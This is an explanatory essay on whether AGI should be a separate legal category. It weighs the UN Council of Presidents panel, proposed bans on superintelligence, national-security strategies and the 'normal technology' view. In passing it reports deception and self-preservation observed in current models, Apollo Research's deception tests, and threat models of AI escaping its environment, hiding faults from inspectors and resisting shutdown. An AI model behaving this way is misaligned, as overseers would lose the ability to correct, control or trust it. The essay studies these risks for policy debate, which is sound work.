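# Is AGI a Distinct Threshold That Needs Its Own Governance?

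## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Several companies have announced that they intend to build it, although researchers disagree about what would count. Governments already have laws that apply to AI, including product liability law, data protection law and statutes on AI itself. They could rely on these laws for AGI and amend them where they fall short. Or they could make AGI a governance category, meaning a class of systems or developers with separate duties and perhaps a separate regulator or international agency.

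A separate legal category for AGI requires a definition, officials who can recognise a system that meets it, and a trigger, a measurable condition that brings the legal duties into force, such as a test result or the amount of computing power used in training. If AGI turns out to be much like slightly less capable systems, lawmakers will have done all this work to mark a difference that doesn't matter. If AGI is very different and they haven't created a separate category, they will be regulating it with rules written for chatbots and hiring software.

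### Three terms and where they came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins. Its earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, about how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilise relations between armed states. He meant systems at least roughly as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and think with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. He concluded in the same paper that the world would ultimately need a new institution, an integrated international security system.

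Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, did not know of that paper when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI in about 2002. Their working title was "Real AI". In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalled finding it too provocative, because narrow AI (systems for particular tasks) is real AI too. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel spread the term from there. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* he also expresses a doubt about the term, because no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general and some systems merely have more generality than others. The man who popularised the term therefore thinks that generality comes in degrees, which is awkward for anyone who wants AGI to mark a threshold. Even now, "few people agree on what AGI is to begin with", according to Scientific American's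 *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, and the differences between formal definitions matter a great deal once a statute has to pick one.

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in the 1990s, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and scientific creativity. Decades earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the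 idea to a 1959 paper by Good and to Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Good's reasoning starts from a machine that is already better than every human designer. AGI only has to match people across most tasks, so it might fall short of that starting point. Anyone who expects AGI to set off an explosion has to explain how it would get there.

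Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, unlike AGI and superintelligence, which are defined by what a system can do. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* draws this contrast explicitly. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, found that some writers have since applied the term to change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, a much lower bar than Karnofsky's.

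### What a phase transition is

Some people compare the arrival of AGI to a phase transition, which in physics is an abrupt change in a system's properties as a condition such as temperature passes a critical value. A pan of water heated at a constant rate at sea level gets steadily hotter but stays liquid until it reaches 100°C. Then it boils, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times the volume of the water it came from. Someone who had only seen water between 20°C and 90°C would have no reason to expect steady heating to cause such a sudden change.

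A phase transition can be fully reversible, as when steam cools and condenses back into water, so the analogy does not support the claim that AGI could not be undone. Water can also change from something like a liquid into something like a gas without boiling, because at pressures above about 218 atmospheres it becomes gradually less dense as it heats up. The two states still differ enormously, but no particular point marks the change from one to the other. AGI could likewise differ in kind from today's systems even if nobody could ever identify the day it arrived.

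Applying the comparison to AI requires saying what corresponds to temperature and what corresponds to steam, and people do this in three ways. Some mean a jump in what systems can do, where training compute rises smoothly but a model goes from failing nearly every task of some type to completing most of them. Others mean a jump in the speed of progress, because AI systems take over the research that improves AI. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. Still others mean a jump in AI's effects on society, where jobs, military power or the authority of states might change abruptly.

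Each of these can happen without the others. Capability can rise sharply while society barely changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that electric power took two to four decades after factories first adopted it to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and the researchers then checked it; it brings together other people's findings and has no new data. Legal or strategic limits could similarly keep AGI on a company's own servers for some time. On this account, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

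Effects can also jump while capability improves steadily. Suppose that software for handling insurance claims gets a few per cent better and cheaper every year. Human clerks remain better value for a long time. Then one year the software becomes better value and the whole industry switches, although the software improved no faster that year than the year before. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defends the general point, arguing that terms such as AGI direct most of the concern to human-like or sufficiently general systems, when AI that is neither could still have extreme and lasting effects.

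METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises the possibility that systems short of AGI will automate much of AI research. Each model might then be only modestly better than the last, with a new one arriving every month instead of every year. A new training method could also produce one large leap, after which progress continues at its old pace. Bostrom thinks the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would be pivotal whether it were abrupt or gradual, so on his view the size of the effect is a separate matter from the speed of the change.

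The three jumps are still connected in practice. Software spreads faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment. But evidence for one jump is not by itself evidence for another, and different officials need different evidence. A safety regulator has to watch what systems can do, because a dangerous capability can cause harm before many people use it, while a labour ministry can usually wait and watch the economy.

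### The five premises

Advocates of separate governance seldom set their argument out in steps. It has five premises:

1. AGI differs in kind from earlier AI.
2. Developers can plausibly build it.
3. It may come soon relative to institutional lead time, meaning the years between deciding to create an institution and its being able to act.
4. Some of its consequences are irreversible.
5. Existing institutions cannot cope with it, and new ones could.

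The conclusion is that governments should treat AGI as a separate category and start building institutions for it before it exists. An essay by Jerome Glenn contains all five premises. Glenn heads the Millennium Project, a think tank, and chairs a panel on AGI for the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly.

Glenn argues in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* that AGI differs in kind because it would add risks from its own independent action, whereas the risks of past technologies came mainly from human misuse. Gubrud argued in 1997 that reproducing human intelligence probably means surpassing it, because a machine with human-level intelligence does not tire and its makers can copy it without twenty years of schooling. Neither argument depends on a sudden jump, and Gubrud himself expected AI to develop through odd and uneven forms that bypass human equivalence. A stronger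 objection to the premise is that the dangers that make AGI seem different might appear earlier, in systems that nobody would call general. Sarma and colleagues think that dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition, and METR says much the same of the risks it lists, though "to lesser degrees". If they are right, a threshold set at AGI would come too late for some of the harms used to justify it.

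The easiest premise to grant is that AGI is plausibly within developers' reach. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio argues from the steady rise in capabilities and the leading companies' declared goals that human-level AI across a broad range of skills is likely if the trends continue. Those who believe that AGI needs fundamentally new approaches can still accept the premise, because "plausibly" sets no date.

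The premise about timing compares how long AGI will take to arrive with how long institutions will take to prepare for it. Fifteen years is soon if the necessary treaty takes twenty. Glenn expects many forms of AGI before the end of the decade and thinks that governance systems will take years to establish. Sarma and colleagues report a far wider spread of forecasts, from one to four years among some credible forecasters to a median of 2047 in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Assessing the premise also requires an estimate of how long the institutions would take, which AGI forecasts alone don't provide.

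Irreversibility matters because most safety regulators learn from accidents. An aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and the regulator changes a rule. This works only if society can still correct each mistake after it happens. Glenn worries that self-improving systems embedded in infrastructure could leave "no way to return to a state of reliable human oversight". He points to deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in current models, which is evidence that some of the conditions for such an outcome exist, but not that the outcome would be permanent. The premise requires only one irreversible consequence of AGI, provided it is bad enough.

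The premise about institutions contains two claims, and writers tend to focus on the claim that existing bodies fall short. According to The Millennium Project's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (2023), governments and organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO had adopted principles for narrow AI but had paid little attention to AGI, and enforcing any agreement on AGI would require a global governance system. Their lack of attention to AGI is weaker evidence that they fall short than an inability to cope with it would be. Glenn reports the objection that new UN machinery is premature until there is more agreement on where existing agencies fall short, and he calls it short-sighted. He compares AGI with global warming to show that international agreement comes slowly and work must therefore start early, but the comparison also shows that governments can know of a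 danger for decades and still, in his words, have "no international system to turn around this looming disaster".

The sooner AGI comes, the more urgent it is to prepare, but the less likely it is that a new institution will be ready. Sarma and colleagues say that if the shortest forecasts are correct, events may overtake much of the preparation. They take this as a reason to hurry, but it could equally be a reason to give powers to agencies that already have staff and a budget.

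### How much each policy needs

"Govern AGI separately" covers policies of very different cost, and some of them need only part of the argument.

| Policy | Difference in kind | Plausible | Soon | Irreversible | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study AGI | as a possibility | yes | no | as a possibility | no |
| Build capacity | no | yes | yes | no | existing ones fall short |
| Regulate AGI as a class | yes | yes | yes | no | both claims |
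| Prohibit AGI | yes | yes | yes | yes | both claims |

Study requires the fewest premises, since its purpose is to find out whether the others are true. Building capacity means hiring people who can test models, setting up channels for reporting incidents and preparing emergency plans. This takes time, so the case for it depends on the premise about timing, but it does not depend on AGI being special because the capacity would be useful against any dangerous system. Regulating AGI as a class does depend on AGI being special, because otherwise the same rules should cover systems on either side of the line. Regulation does not require the harm to be irreversible, since governments regulate many harms they can repair, but irreversibility strengthens the case for requiring a licence in advance over awarding damages afterwards. A prohibition requires every premise in a strong form. Its supporters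 must also show that a ban is enforceable, that no milder regime would be enough, and that the danger outweighs benefits that Glenn himself says humanity stands to lose.

Doubts about individual premises add up. If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The premises are not independent, since a system that differs in kind is presumably more likely to have irreversible effects, so the true figure could be higher. Governments do not wait for better-than-even odds before preparing for a risk. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way. A one-in-three chance is ample reason to fund study and capacity-building. Whether it could justify a ban depends on how bad the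 irreversible outcomes are and on what society would lose from the ban.

People take three main positions on these premises. Supporters of a separate category, including Glenn, accept all five and want licences, treaties or agencies specifically for AGI. Those who see AI as a normal technology deny that AGI would differ in kind and expect it to spread gradually through the economy. They would rely on ordinary law and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. A third group wants to act early without treating AGI as a threshold. They agree that serious dangers may come soon, but they would tie rules to specific dangers and build public capacity now, whether or not anyone ever agrees that AGI has arrived.

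## The case for treating AGI as a separate category

People who believe that AGI will differ in kind from earlier AI disagree about what governments should do about it. Some want the United Nations to certify AGI and perhaps run an agency for it. Others want a ban on superintelligence. Others would leave the matter to national security officials, who would either take control of the technology or stop rival states from getting it.

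### The Council of Presidents and its panel

The fullest case for a UN role comes from the report of a nine-member panel that Jerome Glenn chairs for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), though the report binds no government. The Millennium Project's *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025) describes the Council as a forum of the Assembly's current president and all living former presidents. The Council is not a UN organ, and when the former presidents adopted UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025), they were still hoping that the Assembly would grant them observer status. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* mistakenly attributed the panel's warning to the United Nations itself.

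The Council decided to set up the panel in Seoul in the autumn of 2024. (Its Seoul Declaration is not the one that governments adopted at an AI summit there that May.) AGI was a small part of the meeting. Most of The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024) is about Gaza, Lebanon, Ukraine and Sudan, and one sentence covers the decision to form a committee of experts. In the declaration, the Council asked for a framework and guidelines on the transition to AGI for the General Assembly to consider. David Wood quotes the panel's terms of reference in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on his blog dw2. Under those terms, the panel is to build on earlier international work but concentrate on AGI "that has not yet been achieved".

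The panel's instructions also ask it to "stress the urgency" of the subject. Another passage, in the annex to UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the Dutch translation of the panel's report, calls a special session of the General Assembly probably the fastest and cheapest way to start a global conversation. Campaigners had wanted that session before the panel existed. The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024) carried 230 signatures in September 2024. The panel may be right to recommend a session and call the matter urgent, but these are not independent findings, because its instructions already contained both.

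The report's authority comes more from its members than from its mandate. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that thirty countries commissioned. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Lan Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded two institutes that study catastrophic risk. The others were Renan Araujo, Joon Ho Kwak, Mariana Todorova and José Jaime Villalobos. A Chinese government adviser and Western safety researchers rarely sign the same document about AI. But all nine members thought AGI might well arrive within the decade, and none is known as a sceptic on that question, so their agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

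### What the panel fears and proposes

The panel's reasoning starts from a race. Developers who fear that someone else will reach AGI first put their effort into capability and neglect safety. Glenn adds that good intentions can make this worse: if each company considers itself more responsible than its competitors, each has a moral reason to hurry. The panel wants governments to begin now in order to prevent six outcomes:

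- People lose control of self-improving systems that have become part of infrastructure, and cannot get it back.
- AGI helps states or terrorists to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or directs swarms of autonomous weapons that amount to a new weapon of mass destruction.
- Attackers use AGI against power grids, banks, transport and hospitals, or AGI itself attacks them.
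- A few countries or companies monopolise AGI, with mass unemployment, propaganda and possibly war as the result.
- AGI threatens human survival, through misuse or because it seeks power in pursuit of its own objectives.
- Humanity misses the benefits of AGI, which the panel expects to include cures for cancer and an end to poverty.

Much of this does not require AGI. A system that was very good at biology and useless at everything else would be enough to help someone make a pathogen. A company could dominate an industry with software that is merely cheaper than clerks. The panel's best reasons for a separate category are the outcomes in which the system itself is the source of danger. Generality matters in those cases because a system that can plan, persuade, write code and earn money has many ways around any single obstacle. The panel's evidence for such behaviour includes tests by Apollo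 Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Those tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, which the panel does not regard as AGI, so part of the worry also applies to systems that are not AGI.

The panel also differs from those who want a ban, because it wants to secure AGI's benefits and hopes that someone will build AGI under supervision.

The panel offers four proposals for the special session. One is a global observatory that would track research relevant to AGI and give member states early warning. It would draw on the UN's new scientific panel on AI and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are. This proposal is the cheapest of the four and the easiest to defend, since it would be useful even to a government that doubts AGI is coming.

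A framework convention on AGI would be a treaty in which states first agree on aims and then add detailed obligations in protocols. States protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and limits on particular chemicals two years later. The AGI convention would define tiers of risk, each with a matching response. Lower tiers might need only common standards or licences, while the riskiest work might move into joint research facilities, and some developments would be banned. The panel does not specify the boundaries between tiers.

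In both the English text that Wood reproduces and the Dutch translation, the report's proposal for certification only repeats an earlier sentence about the need to build governance structures. Glenn's essay fills this gap by proposing that certifiers identify best practices and verify that an AGI is aligned with human values, stays under control, does not deceive and was developed securely. But the panel says that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the worst risks with high confidence. If developers don't know how to make an AGI safe, a conscientious certifier would have to refuse every application. Certification would then work as a ban until the science improved, which is close to what supporters of prohibition openly ask for.

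The panel is cautious about creating an agency and asks only for a feasibility study. It mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model but warns that AGI is much harder to govern than nuclear energy. Glenn explains that this is because uranium cannot rewrite its own atomic code, is not smarter than people, and undergoes reactions that physicists understand. These differences are a good reason to start early, but also a reason to doubt that the model would transfer.

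The panel relies most on the premise about timing. It argues for acting before AGI exists because institutions take years to build and AGI may arrive before they are ready. It assumes, without arguing for it, that new UN bodies could cope, which is half of the premise about institutions. Its members find it hard to imagine global coordination without UN leadership, and they observe that only the UN includes every country in the process. This supports the UN's legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the UN could make a laboratory in California or Beijing stop a training run. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and a convention binds only the states that join it.

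### Glenn's three kinds of AI

Glenn bases his own argument on dividing AI into narrow, general and super. He thinks public debate goes wrong because people use one word for three things that need very different rules. In his scheme, narrow AI includes both programs that diagnose cancer and chatbots that write code, make pictures and summarise reports. General AI could learn, reason abstractly, edit its own code to become more intelligent, and act autonomously on problems nobody had prepared it for. Super AI would set its own goals and act in ways humans could neither control nor understand. AI agents fall into a grey area between narrow and general.

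Many researchers would object to calling a chatbot narrow when it can discuss almost any subject. The label makes sense only because Glenn's idea of generality includes autonomy and self-modification as well as breadth. The panel's definition doesn't include autonomy or self-modification, since a system could match people on most cognitive tasks without changing its own code. A system that was good only at AI research, on the other hand, might improve itself while remaining poor at legal work.

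In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council of Presidents, Glenn (2026) divided AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and he noted that some people say it is already here. Middle AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively. He thought this could happen in two to five years, and that without regulation such a system "might not be able to be turned off". Later AGI is the transition to superintelligence beyond human control.

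This revision creates a problem for the proposed treaty. If governments had adopted the panel's 2025 definition, they might now be arguing over whether the treaty was already in force, while the capability Glenn considers most dangerous was still years away. The same slides include a different test, which Glenn attributes to the head of Microsoft AI. Under this test, a system should be shut down when it can improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. None of these conditions requires matching humans across most tasks, so an official could check for all four without deciding whether the system was AGI.

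Glenn would treat AGI separately mainly because he distinguishes misuse by people from independent action by machines. Law mostly works on people, who change their behaviour when threatened with prison or damages. If the system itself chooses the harmful action, the law has to threaten whoever built or released it, and regulators need assurance about how the system will behave before it is running. Glenn therefore wants national licensing for AGI, with rules for the system's own conduct as well as rules against misuse.

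Glenn's history is too simple, because technologies have always been able to hurt people without anyone intending it. The Chernobyl explosion was an accident, and generations of builders installed asbestos in good faith. A hazard that can respond to the people trying to contain it, for example by hiding a fault from inspectors, would be new. The panel puts this better than Glenn does when it describes AGI making and carrying out plans faster or more cleverly than humans can recognise and answer them. But this danger depends on how well a system can plan and act, and agents in Glenn's grey area can already do both to some extent.

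Glenn compares the three kinds of AI to a child, a teenager and an adult to explain why governments should act at the transition to AGI and not later. Parents control a small child's meals and bedtime, but they have only some influence over a teenager and none over an adult, so they have to teach their values early. Glenn claims that superintelligence would be beyond regulation and that AGI is the last stage at which rules could still shape it. Parents, however, can draw on the experience of billions of earlier families, while governments have no earlier transition to AGI to learn from. Children also grow up gradually, yet the law sets a specific age at which they become adults. Glenn could likewise accept that AI develops gradually and still want a legal threshold.

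He also says that, in one survey, half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from failure to control AI at 10 per cent or more. The figure traces back to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which fewer than 200 people answered that question. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. The result is fair evidence that serious researchers worry about loss of control, but a poor basis for estimating the size of the risk.

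Glenn draws on a study by his own think tank for the details of regulation. The think tank asked 55 AGI experts and leaders 22 questions, then asked 299 people from 47 countries to rate the rules and institutions that the answers suggested. Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which Glenn wrote, gives the totals as 40 regulations and five models of global governance. Because the ratings only record which rules futurists, diplomats and lawyers liked, we can't use them to determine which would work.

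### The complaint about the UN's scientific panel

The UN now has an official expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which publishes annual reports and thematic briefs. Supporters of a separate category complain that it overlooks AGI. In March, the signatories of an open letter in Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) addressed the panel's co-chairs, the Secretary-General and the General Assembly's president, and asked again for a special session on AGI alone. In April, Fair Observer's opinion piece *The UN’s New AI Panel* (2026) urged the Secretary-General to make AGI the panel's main focus and to have Bengio, whom it called the panel's only AGI expert, start a working group.

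According to Glenn's slides from May, Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, replied that it has no AGI working group, though one group covers misalignment and related security and safety problems. He said most members worry more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the concentration of power. He reported resistance to anything that seemed hypothetical, from ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, which makes it hard to dismiss as lobbying. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not loss of control as a plausible consequence.

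The published result was less one-sided than he feared. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". This is almost exactly Glenn's distinction, applied to AI in general. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists seven domains in the July assessment, and none is named AGI. The complaint is therefore right about how the panel organises its work, but it is weaker on substance because the panel still identified the danger that is supposed to require a separate AGI category.

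### Prohibiting superintelligence

Many people who share the UN panel's fears think supervision would come too late. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Bengio and Russell both signed, as did people with little else in common, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. Russell argued that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own leaders speak of a risk of extinction.

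The statement draws its line at AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. On its face, that permits AGI, and it also protects the specialised systems that most people want. ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, makes the same distinction in a petition that dw2 reproduces, contrasting specialised AI that advances science and medicine with superintelligence that would endanger national and global security.

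Officials could prove a violation of a ban on superintelligence only by examining a finished superintelligence, and by then the ban would have failed. Its supporters therefore have to prohibit something earlier. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) proposes to prevent superintelligence for twenty years by forbidding several of the steps towards it. The plan would outlaw AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can break out of the environment their developers run them in. Licences would limit how generally capable the remaining models could become. After that, countries would build a lasting international system of oversight and, once scientists understood intelligence far better, attempt transformative AI under human control.

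The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has argued for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that shows what such a ban might involve. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Owners of any cluster more powerful than about sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The draft also bans research that would make AI training much more efficient, because a better algorithm could produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the limit allows.

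These limits fall far below superintelligence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and the limit is a twentieth of that. MIRI's researchers accept such a low limit because they think nobody knows how much more capability is safe, and they prefer a wide margin to a limit that turns out to be slightly too high. But most people who support a ban on superintelligence probably don't expect it to rule out training another GPT-4. The main difficulty with this position is that a workable treaty might have to forbid much more than the public statement does.

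Some campaigners oppose building AGI itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that high autonomy, generality and intelligence are each manageable, but that combining all three is dangerous. His reasons include misuse and loss of control. He predicts that such systems would give terrorists and rogue states new means of attack without giving everyone else equal means of defence, and that companies effectively run by AI would compete too fast for humans to comprehend.

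Supporters of prohibition rely most on irreversibility, since a government that expects no second chance has reason to forbid the first attempt. Their case depends less on timing. If superintelligence is fifty years away, a ban on it alone would impose almost no burden in the meantime, although a limit on training runs would impose a heavy one from the first day. They mostly assume that enough states would comply and that inspectors would catch the rest. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also warn that new training methods could weaken it, since its limits depend on computing power remaining a good guide to what a model can do.

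### Control by national governments

The national-security version rests on the same expectation of abrupt, enormous change, and its conclusion is that the most important question is which state will hold the resulting power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He added the growth in computing power to the gains in algorithmic efficiency and argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was likely by 2027. That jump, he argued, could produce systems able to do the work of an AI researcher. Millions of copies could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and superintelligence would follow.

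Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of even a year or two could then decide a war. He cited the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology a few decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large Iraqi army and suffered very few losses. If AI did decades of military research in a few years, the first country to have it might gain a similar advantage over every other country. He concluded that no start-up should be in charge of such a powerful technology, and predicted in 2024 that the US government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the secrecy and physical security of a weapons programme. He also argued that a comfortable lead over China would allow more time for safety research. Companies still build the leading American models, but his case for tight security and an American lead remains influential.

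Aschenbrenner's plan is to win the race to AGI, which would put the technology in the hands of one country. The UN panel hopes to prevent both the race and that outcome. Aschenbrenner would answer that the race exists whether or not democracies take part. But a rival government that accepts his premises has a strong reason to stop the project from succeeding. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from this problem. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

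*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects both an American monopoly and a moratorium. It argues that a huge government project would be impossible to hide, and that China would treat it as a threat to its survival. A moratorium would fail because military planners want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a pause, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. In its view, the great powers are already heading for a stand-off that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

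Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to keep the stand-off stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, and by building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians. The proposal combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by limiting who can obtain a capability. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium and would guard the trained parameters of powerful models against theft. They would also invest in domestic chipmaking so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off supply.

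This version relies most on the difference in kind, here a military one. Sabotaging another country's data centres makes sense only if AI might give one state lasting dominance over all the others, and would be a reckless response to slightly better software. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on timing, whereas deterrence could in principle continue for as long as states can watch and threaten each other. Both proposals assume that security services can handle the problem, and the deterrence plan needs hardly any new institutions because intelligence agencies and armed forces already exist. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore accept that superintelligence would be unlike any earlier technology but see no need for a UN agency to govern it.

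Their plan also needs a threshold that rival governments can recognise from outside. Seismologists on other continents can detect a nuclear test, but a company that gradually hands over its AI research to machines gives no comparable signal. If Chinese analysts see American models improving each month, they have to decide which month's improvement amounts to a bid for dominance, and the Americans have to guess what they will decide. A premature attack could start a war over an ordinary product, but waiting too long would make an attack useless.

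## The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, deny that there is a threshold for governments to watch for. They expect AI to keep improving, perhaps quickly, without reaching any level at which its effects on the world suddenly change. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their long essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. A month later they added *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, and in May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their reply to a critic, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

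The word "normal" has misled some readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They want governments to treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies, not as a new species.

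Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that AI will stop improving. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, because they argue that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities improve quickly. Neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether they are right. Benchmark scores therefore can't settle the matter, and the evidence has to come from what people do with AI and what happens as a result.

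### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Invention can be very fast while diffusion takes decades. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so they care much more about the speed of diffusion than about the speed of invention.

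One reason for the delay is that mistakes can do serious harm. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool had in effect relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most still use decades-old statistical methods, which are easier to check. Self-driving cars improve through experience, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because their developers could not let them learn by crashing.

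Organisations are slow to adapt to new technology even where nobody could get hurt. Factories were slow to gain from electricity because putting electric motors in an old building did little for efficiency. The gains came once owners rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI in offices, where much of what people know about their work is not written down where a model could learn it.

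Proponents of this view think ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months because people were curious about it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but in May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still found average economic growth, American unemployment below 5 per cent and rising employment among radiologists. This evidence is consistent with slow diffusion, but it doesn't refute anyone who expects mass unemployment only once AGI arrives, because the economy would look the same shortly before then.

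Some definitions of AGI require a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this target will keep moving, because a task becomes cheap once machines can do it and people then turn to tasks that machines can't yet do. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. People can keep shifting to new work in this way as long as they can still do something better than machines. If a system picked up each new task as fast as people invented it, they would have no new work to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor assume no such system will exist in the period they describe.

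Slow diffusion does not protect against criminals, because a hacker can use a tool on the day it comes out, even if a hospital may spend years adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this, and they base their argument about misuse instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

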